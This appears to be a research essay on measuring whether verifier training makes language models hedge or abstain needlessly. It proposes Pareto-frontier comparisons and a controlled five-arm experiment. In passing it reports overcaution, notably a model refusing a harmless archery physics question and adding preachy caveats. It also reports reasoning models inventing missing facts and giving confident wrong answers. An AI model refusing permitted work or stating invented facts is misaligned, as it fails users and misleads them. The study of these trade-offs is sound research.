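A model can learn to express doubt just by imitating examples. Nyandwi and colleagues tested two models built on the same 7B base, OLMo-3, before either had gone through preference training or reinforcement learning. The model trained on examples of long reasoning expressed doubt in 33.1% of its responses, compared with 1.0% for the model trained on ordinary assistant examples. Larger thinking models expressed doubt less often. In one family, the rate fell from 66.7% with 2 billion parameters to 43.7% with 32 billion.

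None of this training taught models to verify solutions, although thinking models often check their own steps. VeriThinker did train models to judge solutions, and they became less likely to write "Wait". We therefore can't assume that doubt in a reasoning trace comes from practice at verification.

### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

A user who reads only the answer may never see this doubt. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some left out a necessary fact, and others rested on a false premise or had no known answer. The paper counted caveats and partial answers as abstention, so its measure also covers many hedges.

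Researchers compared two reasoning models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by an average of 24%. The reasoning traces contained more expressions of uncertainty, but the models still gave definite final answers, often after inventing the missing information. A longer reasoning budget made the Qwen-based model more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell.

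Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 at successive stages of its training. Abstention generally improved after training on examples and then on preferences, though it got worse on questions with missing context. Abstention then fell after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. This fits the earlier argument that a reward gives no incentive to abstain if guessing carries no penalty. Some of the earlier improvement may reflect familiarity with the test, since Tülu 3's training examples included the coconot set and *AbstentionBench* takes some of its questions from the same collection.

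These models are now old, but the 2026 DeclineCraft results match the main finding, with reasoning again turning many abstentions into false rejections.

Needless abstention seems to have been uncommon in *AbstentionBench*. Kirichenko and colleagues report high *precision*, which means that most abstentions were on questions that called for them. But precision depends heavily on what share of the questions are unanswerable. For example, a model might abstain on 60% of unanswerable questions and 3% of answerable ones. If the two kinds are equally common, 95% of its abstentions are appropriate. If only one question in 50 is unanswerable, which may be closer to ordinary use, 29% are appropriate.

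### Safety disclaimers are a different complaint

Users who complain about caveats often object to warnings and lectures rather than doubt over facts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (March 2026) announced an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. Users had said that the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, refused questions it could have answered safely and sounded "overly cautious or preachy", particularly on sensitive topics. OpenAI says the new version cuts unnecessary refusals and caveats.

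The main example is a request for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 Instant first said it couldn't help anyone hit a real target, then offered physics lessons and calculations with fictional numbers. GPT-5.3 Instant agreed to help and asked about the bow, the arrow and the wind. The older model was cautious about what the user might do with the answer but showed no doubt about the physics.

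GPT-5.2 Instant, which users found too cautious about safety, was overconfident in another example from the same announcement. When asked about the biggest baseball signing of the 2025–26 offseason, it named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets and explained the deal's importance at length, without hedging. OpenAI points out that Soto signed in the previous offseason.

Cutting caveats doesn't seem to have made the new model less accurate. On OpenAI's test of higher-stakes subjects such as medicine and law, its rate of invented or false statements was lower than the previous model's, by 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) also reports results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. The new model scored 4.0 points higher on hedging when no further information could settle the matter, and 4.4 points higher on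 asking for important missing information, though its overall score fell by 1.3 points. A developer can apparently remove needless caveats while improving the hedges that users need, but the card doesn't explain which training changes produced either result.

Sadi and colleagues measured both safety caveats and hedges in the same five models. On harmless questions with a safety angle, such as why you should never mix bleach and ammonia, 90.8% of answers included a safety caveat when the user gave no identity, and 94.4% did when the user claimed to be a physician. Many of these caveats were surely appropriate, because the questions were about danger. But counting them as hedges would make the models look extremely unsure, even though nearly nine in ten of their correct factual answers had no hedge.

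The distinction also matters for tracing causes. Verifier training gives a model practice at finding errors, so if it affects the model's other answers, it will probably make the model express more doubt about whether something is true. Warnings about arrows and chemicals more plausibly come from safety training.

### Honesty tests in system cards

A system card is the test report a developer publishes when it releases a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, includes results from AA-Omniscience. This test asks factual questions on 41 topics and doesn't let the model look anything up. The net score is right answers minus wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero.

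Mythos 5.1 had a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 0.57. If that is a share of all the questions, the model got at least 57% right and at most 21.5% wrong. It abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but within the margin of error, so the extra right and wrong answers nearly canceled out.

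This scoring is the λ = 1 rule described earlier, under which a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. Abstaining more often barely lowered the score of Mythos 5, the older model. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that Mythos 5 was too cautious, and someone who wanted to avoid errors would prefer it.

The newest Claude model also shows a kind of overconfidence, in research rather than trivia. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's November card on an exercise in which teams of experts worked with Mythos 5.2. According to the card, the model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work and was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty".

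Anthropic checks for excessive hedging, but only in a narrow area. The September card describes an automated audit in which two investigator models each put Claude through about 2,100 test scenarios. One measure, "evasiveness on controversial topics", covers refusals and "overly hedged answers" to socially or politically sensitive questions. A model could do well on this measure and still hedge on settled factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is.

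Tests of users' premises are similarly one-sided. Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists a false-premise test, which measures whether the model objects when a question assumes something untrue. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, reports that the model achieved the best results of any Claude model on nearly every honesty measure. But neither the Mythos Preview card's list of honesty tests nor the honesty section of the September card mentions a matching test of true premises, which would be needed to catch a model that objects to everything. RPCBench includes 4,400 sound requests, which shows that such a control is feasible.

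### Why these comparisons can't isolate verifier training

Evidence that models hedge too little overall doesn't rule out that verifier training causes some needless hedging. A model that hedged far too little before the training might learn a few needless hedges and still hedge too little in total. To detect this, researchers would need to compare the model with the same model trained without the verifier training, which they can't do from release notes.

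A change in hedging between two versions of an assistant does not show the effect of verifier training, because companies change many things between releases. Suppose a new version hedges 8% of its right answers, down from 10%. Verifier training might have raised the rate by three percentage points while new preference data lowered it by five. Verifier training might also have had no effect, or have caused the whole drop. The system card for GPT-5.3 Instant describes the training data only in broad terms, such as public information and material from users. A company can also change the instructions its app gives the model, which would alter the wording of answers without any training.

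User complaints are also biased because anyone can see a needless caveat, but a person who receives a confident wrong answer may never find out it was wrong. A developer who responds mainly to complaints will therefore hear more about excessive caution than about missing hedges.

Comparing different models at one time, as with Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 earlier, doesn't solve the problem. Even the matched pairs in the reasoning studies differ in more than one way, because training a model to think at length changes the examples it sees, the length of its responses and often the rewards. Nyandwi and colleagues say their comparisons don't isolate the effect of any one training stage.

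The Tülu 3 results come closest, since each stage of training starts from the model that the previous stage produced. They link a fall in abstention to the stage of reinforcement learning with checkable results. But that stage rewarded the model for solving mathematics problems and following precise instructions, and didn't train it to judge anyone's work.

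## Measuring the tradeoff as a Pareto frontier

To isolate the effect of verifier training, researchers would need to train copies of one model in different ways and give them all the same tests. They would also need to distinguish a better judge from a harsher one, which no single score can do. Two plots can show the difference, one for the claims each model judges and one for the answers it gives.

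### The claims plot and the answers plot

The claims plot needs pairs of items that differ only in the fault. *RPCBench* (2026) has 400 such pairs, each made up of a sound request for recommendations and a copy with one false premise. The 11 models tested flagged 49.45% of the false premises and hardly any sound requests. In 49.05% of the pairs, the model flagged the flawed copy but not the sound one. A model that flagged everything or nothing would score 0 on this paired measure.

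The horizontal axis of the claims plot shows the share of true claims that a model accepts, and the vertical axis shows the share of false claims that it rejects. A perfect model would be at (100, 100). A model that accepts everything is at (100, 0), one that rejects everything is at (0, 100), and guessing produces points on the line between them. Psychologists use a mirror image of this plot, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

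The answers plot covers questions that the model answers itself. Its horizontal axis shows the share of correct answers that the model states plainly, and its vertical axis shows the share of wrong answers that it hedges or withholds. For example, the five open models that Sadi and colleagues tested would together fall at about (89, 25).

When a model withholds an answer, researchers can't tell whether the answer would have been right, so they can ask again and require one. They should also report hedges and abstentions separately.

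Unlike the claims plot, the answers plot can make a model look worse when it has improved. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. Half are careless slips, of which it hedges 80%, and half are deep misunderstandings, of which it hedges 20%, so it hedges 50 errors in all. If training removes 40 of the slips and changes nothing else, the model hedges 18 of its remaining 60 errors, and its score on the vertical axis falls from 50% to 30%. A fair comparison should therefore include a separate plot for questions on which both models give the same answer.

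### Tracing the base model's frontier

Prompting alone can move a model to many points on the claims plot. Telling it to reject only clear errors moves it toward the bottom right, and telling it to reject anything doubtful moves it toward the top left. The best of these points form its *Pareto frontier*, where neither rate can improve without the other getting worse. To evaluate verifier training, we need to know whether it moves the model beyond this frontier or only along it, which a prompt could do more easily.

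Researchers can trace the frontier more systematically by having the model rate how likely each claim is to be wrong, then calculating both rates at several cutoffs. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham did this with people's ratings of news stories.

Researchers can also vary the number of checks a claim must pass. Extra checks catch more errors but also reject more correct claims, as with the eight-check rule described earlier.

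Here is an invented example. A base model produces these results under three prompts:

| Prompt | True claims accepted | False claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 60% |
| Middle | 88% | 75% |
| Strict | 75% | 85% |

A developer could also reach any point on a straight line between two of these points by choosing at random between their two prompts for each claim. Suppose one training method produces Verifier A, at (78, 84), and another produces Verifier B, at (90, 85).

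Verifier A rejects nine points more false claims than the base model does with the middle prompt, which looks like progress. But between the strict and middle prompts, the base model gives up 10 points of rejection for 13 points of acceptance. At 78% acceptance it would therefore reject

85 − 3 × (10/13) ≈ 82.7%

of false claims. Verifier A gains only about 1 point over that, so nearly all of its apparent progress is movement along the old frontier. At 90% acceptance, the base model would reject

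75 − 2 × (15/7) ≈ 70.7%

of false claims. Verifier B rejects 85%, a gain of about 14 points.

Verifier A's gain could easily be due to chance. If the test has 1,000 false claims, the margin of error on Verifier A's 84% is about ±2.3 points. Shrinking that margin to the size of the gain would take roughly 3,000 false claims, and the base model's frontier also has sampling error.

### Dominance, area and averages

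One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. Verifier B dominates the base model's middle and strict settings, so anyone would prefer it to either, however they weigh the two kinds of error. It doesn't dominate the lenient setting, which accepts more true claims. Verifier A doesn't dominate any of the three settings, and none of them dominates it, so comparing it with the base model required interpolation.

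The area under a frontier summarizes all the settings. If we add the two corners where a model accepts or rejects everything, the base model's area is 0.86 out of 1. This is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one, counting ties as half. Higham recommends the equivalent area under the ROC curve for tests of misinformation training. The more common measure is the gap between people's average ratings of true and false items, which can grow just because people use the rating scale differently.

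Comparing the areas under the frontiers can also be misleading. If researchers test Verifier A at only one setting and join that point to the corners, its area is 0.81, which is lower than the base model's even though the point lies slightly above the base model's frontier. Researchers therefore need to test the trained model at several settings too. In addition, about four fifths of the base model's area comes from settings that accept fewer than 75% of true claims, which few developers would choose. A developer who needs 90% acceptance should compare the frontiers near that rate.

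Combining the two rates into a single average hides more information. The base model averages 81.5% with the middle prompt and Verifier A averages 81%, so Verifier A looks slightly worse.

Overall accuracy also depends on how common false claims are. If 10% of claims are false, Verifier B is right 89.5% of the time, while the base model with its lenient prompt is right 91.5% of the time. If half the claims are false, Verifier B is right 87.5% of the time and the base model 77.5%. Neither axis of the claims plot depends on how common errors are, so researchers can draw the frontier once and let each developer pick a point based on their own error rate and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Verifier B might beat 91.5% if it were given a lenient prompt too, but that would have to be tested.

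### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports a frontier of this kind for CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to criticize code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded what they had done. They then compared several critiques of each program, rating whether each one caught the inserted bug, invented others or nitpicked, and ranking the critiques overall. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to score well on it.

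The researchers noticed that longer critiques caught more bugs and also contained more false or trivial complaints. To control this, they had the system generate 28 candidate critiques of each program and choose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + w × number of passages criticized

A larger w favors longer critiques. Four values of w traced a curve between thoroughness and spurious complaints, without any retraining.

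Without this search, CriticGPT was sometimes less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT, though its complaints were more often right. This comparison alone doesn't show whether training did more than move the model along a frontier, because ordinary ChatGPT had received much more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount, CriticGPT caught more problems and its complaints were more often right, so its training had moved it beyond that version's result. Contractors working with CriticGPT went beyond the frontier for models alone because they deleted many of its bad comments.

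Most of the programs used in training contained bugs, so the training could have been one-sided. Instructing the contractors to favor critiques that were accurate and avoided nitpicks probably prevented this. An invented flaw therefore lowered the critic's reward even when the program also had a real one.

The published curve was measured on code with known bugs, so it isn't quite a claims plot. It shows how often a critique of faulty code includes a spurious complaint, and a critic could do well on it while reporting bugs in many correct programs. McAleese and colleagues also didn't know which point on the curve would be best for training other models. Finding out would have cost too much, because they would have had to repeat the whole training process for each point.

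The published evidence for OpenAI's later code reviewer instead measures how often programmers acted on its comments. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that programmers inside the company changed their code in response to 52.7% of them. That figure by itself is weak evidence of how well the reviewer judges code. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) points out that a review system can raise the accuracy of its comments by dropping those most likely to be wrong, and that the resulting figure won't show how many of the dropped comments were right.

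### People trained to spot misinformation

Psychologists face the same measurement problem when they teach people to recognize false news. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment in which a general warning about misleading posts lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. On a test with only false headlines, the warning would have looked like a success.

Their reanalysis found that misinformation games only made people stricter, while the larger analysis by Simchon and colleagues found better discernment. Stafford explains the larger analysis in *Helping people spot misinformation* with ROC curves. The trained group's curve bows further toward the ideal corner along its whole length, which corresponds to moving beyond a frontier.

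A third analysis makes it harder to settle the dispute by comparing sample sizes. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. It found that media literacy lessons and inoculation made people more inclined to call news false but no better at telling true news from false. Paying people improved their discernment without making them stricter. If the payments were for accuracy, they resemble a verifier reward that counts correct acceptances as well as correct rejections, although people and language models may respond to rewards very differently.

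### Counting hedges

The answers plot depends on an accurate count of hedges. The simplest method is a word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses one with entries such as "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", and ignores a match if a word like "not" appears in the three words before it. Such lists are easy to reproduce, but they miss hedges their makers didn't anticipate.

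*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) compared how well a word list and a language model detected hedging in 200 sentences that experts had labeled. The list found 62% of the hedged sentences and the model found 79%, and nearly every sentence that either flagged was hedged. Kwon also wrote a set of unusual hedges and added forty terms to the list to catch them. This raised the share found from 25% to 92%, but the expanded list found only 14% of a new set of unusual hedges.

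A word list that misses some hedges can still compare models fairly if it misses the same share in each, but the share may differ between models. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied one list of 18 hedging cues to several groups of models and compared the results with a language model's labels. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.70 for four chat models from different families, 0.38 for models that shared a Llama base but had different later training, and 0.14 for a similar group built on Qwen. An experiment on verifier training would also compare models that share a base, so a word list could be unreliable there too.

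For example, verifier training might teach a model to write "I could not confirm this" where it used to write "possibly". A count based on the list of hedging phrases would then fall, even though the model hedged as often as before. To detect this, people who don't know which version of the model wrote each reply should label the hedging in a sample of replies from every version.

The amount of hedging measured also depends on which part of the reply researchers count. Among the Llama models, Zhang and colleagues found gaps in hedging of up to 76.5 percentage points over whole replies, but only up to 19.5 points in final paragraphs. Much of the difference probably comes from models that reason aloud before answering. A user who reads only the conclusion sees the smaller gap, so hedging in the final paragraph is the better main measure, with doubt in the reasoning reported separately.

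### Reply length

A limit on reply length can reverse the result of an experiment. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked models multiple-choice questions, told them "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" whether or not they had been right, and let them reply before reading their final answer. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the same 1,000 questions:

| Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
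|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

The user's objection seems to do slight harm with the short limit, though the loss is within the margin of error. It clearly helps with the long limit, because the model has room to work through the problem again.

Lee explains the change in accuracy with a simple rule. If a model starts with accuracy a, corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

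(1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when a is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B, whose initial accuracy was 66%, the break-even accuracy is about 59% with the short limit and 76% with the long one. The same rates of caving and correcting can therefore raise accuracy on hard questions and lower it on easy ones.

Lee also tried steering the model to stop it from caving. At one steering strength, this cut caving from 6.1% to zero but also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%, so the model had moved along a frontier between stubbornness and openness. However, the model had to answer without reasoning in these tests, and Lee's other results suggest that caving and correcting are less closely linked when it can reason.

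Reply limits can especially distort studies of verifier training. In the mathematics experiments described earlier, a 7B model trained to judge wrote about a quarter as much as one trained to solve, so a tight limit would cut off the solver far more often and make the verifier look more decisive. Every model should have the same generous limit, and researchers should report how many replies still hit it. Even with a limit of 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 38.7% of its right answers when its reply was cut off, compared with 12.4% when it finished.

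### Unreliable graders and related items

Language models usually grade these tests, and their mistakes can obscure an effect. Suppose a grader correctly labels 90% of hedged replies and 90% of plain replies. If training doubles a model's true hedging rate from 10% to 20%, the measured rate will rise from 18% to 26%. The measured increase is 8 percentage points instead of 10, but the rate no longer appears to double.

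Researchers can test a grader on cases with known answers before they rely on it. *We Fixed the Scorer First* tested its scorer on 12 deliberately faulty variants, and the scorer rejected all 12 and made no false rejections. The test was sensible, but 12 variants are too few to rule out a scorer that misses about one faulty variant in five.

In the DeclineCraft study, Thakur and colleagues found that some of their conclusions about reasoning depended on whether they counted denials of the user's premise as abstentions. Researchers should therefore choose their scoring rules before they see the results.

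Related items can make a result look more certain than it is. Ten flawed versions of one proof aren't ten independent tests, because a verifier that misunderstands the proof may misjudge them all. If verdicts on versions of the same proof have a correlation of 0.3, then 1,000 items in groups of ten carry about as much information as 270 independent ones. *We Fixed the Scorer First* reports in its full title that correcting for such clusters eliminated its own result on planted defects.

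### What a hedge costs the reader

The answers plot treats every needless hedge as equally bad, but the harm depends on how readers respond to it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), in its review of earlier research, describes phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." as reducing people's reliance on wrong suggestions. Interviews and comments in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) suggest that people often take uncertainty as a cue to check an answer rather than as a precise measurement, and some trusted the signal less after noticing that it didn't match the answer's quality.

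*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether the placement of hedges matters. The 210 participants read recorded dialogues in which a person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place, and they decided whether to accept each move or step in. The AI had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time. In the three versions described here, participants couldn't see the board. One group read a precise description of the piece. Another read the same description with hedges that the researchers had placed on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For a third group, the hedges appeared wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high.

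| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Hedges from the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

Hedges on known errors reduced acceptance of wrong moves by a barely statistically significant amount (p = 0.049) and did not significantly reduce acceptance of right moves. No real system could place hedges this way, because it would have to know which of its answers were wrong.

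Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. They made the AI sound much less confident, but had no significant effect on acceptance of either right or wrong moves compared with the description alone. Acceptance of the 13 hedged right moves fell from 87% to 49%, but Poelitz and colleagues only describe this drop and didn't test it separately. Their conclusion that badly placed hedges can do more harm than good is plausible, but these acceptance figures don't establish it.

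A study of verifier training could show readers the hedges its own models write. If needless hedges turn out to do little harm, a developer could accept a point further left on the answers plot.

### The missing experiment

The direct test would start from one chat model and train copies of it on the same problems for the same number of steps. It needs five arms:

| Arm | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
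| Base | None | Supplies the frontiers for comparison |
| Solver | Rewarded for solving the problems | Shows what any further training of this kind changes |
| Balanced verifier | Rewarded for judging solutions, half of them wrong | Shows the effect of learning to judge |
| One-sided verifier | The same, with 95% of the solutions wrong | Shows the effect of rewarding rejection almost every time |
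| Separate verifier | Balanced training, stored in an adapter | Shows whether keeping the weights apart prevents spillover |

The solver arm is essential because reinforcement learning can change the length and wording of a model's outputs regardless of what it rewards. Comparing the balanced verifier with the solver therefore measures the effect of learning to judge, and comparing the two verifiers without adapters measures the effect of one-sided data.

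The separate verifier also provides a check on the tests. It is identical to the base model when its adapter is off, so any difference between their scores must come from chance or a measurement error. Testing it with the adapter on shows how a verifier responds when someone uses it as an assistant.

Each arm then takes tests at all four distances:

| Distance | Test | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
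| The checking task | Matched correct and flawed solutions, from the training subject and a neighboring one | Claims plot |
| Users' claims | Requests that mention a true or false fact in passing, with nobody asking for a check | Claims plot, counting objections as rejections |
| The model's own answers | Easy, medium and hard factual questions in ordinary chat | Answers plot, drawn separately for each level of difficulty |
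| Unrelated tasks | Trip planning, editing and simple tool use | Needless questions, warnings and refusals |

The prompts for the last three distances should not mention confidence or offer "I don't know" as an option, because doing so can itself change how often a model abstains. Each test also needs several wordings, because a habit like Claude Haiku 4.5's tendency to answer "No" to correct sums can depend on the phrasing.

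Researchers can trace the base model's frontier at each of the first three distances by changing its instructions, for example from "state your best answer plainly" to "flag anything you might have wrong". The trained model should land on this frontier if verifier training only makes it readier to reject, and beyond it if the training improves its judgment. If the training instills general doubt, the model would give fewer plain correct answers on easy questions while hedging few or no additional errors, and it would hesitate in the unrelated tasks.

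Every trained arm needs several runs with different random seeds, because two runs of the same training can produce noticeably different models. Testing one run on more questions doesn't reduce this variation. If runs typically differ by about 3 percentage points, five runs per arm can measure the difference between two arms to within about 4.4 points. Detecting a smaller effect would take more runs.

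Making many comparisons also raises the risk of a false alarm. Comparing four trained arms with the base model at four distances gives 16 tests. If training had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would be 56%. Researchers could name one main outcome in advance, such as the share of correct answers to easy questions that the model states plainly, and adjust the other results for the number of tests.

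Hesitation is also harder to measure on unrelated tasks, because nobody knows beforehand what form it might take. A language model could read the outputs and suggest patterns, such as "asks for confirmation before booking", but *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% to 95% of the patterns proposed by existing methods were false. The paper's method, DISCO, repeatedly tests each suggestion on new outputs and keeps the expected share of false discoveries below a chosen limit, which was 10% in the experiments. DISCO examines one model at a time, but researchers could adapt it to look for differences between the base model and a verifier.

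A second stage could test whether models trained on a verifier's rewards pick up its habits. Each verifier would supply the rewards for training a fresh copy of the base model to write solutions, and that copy would take the same tests.
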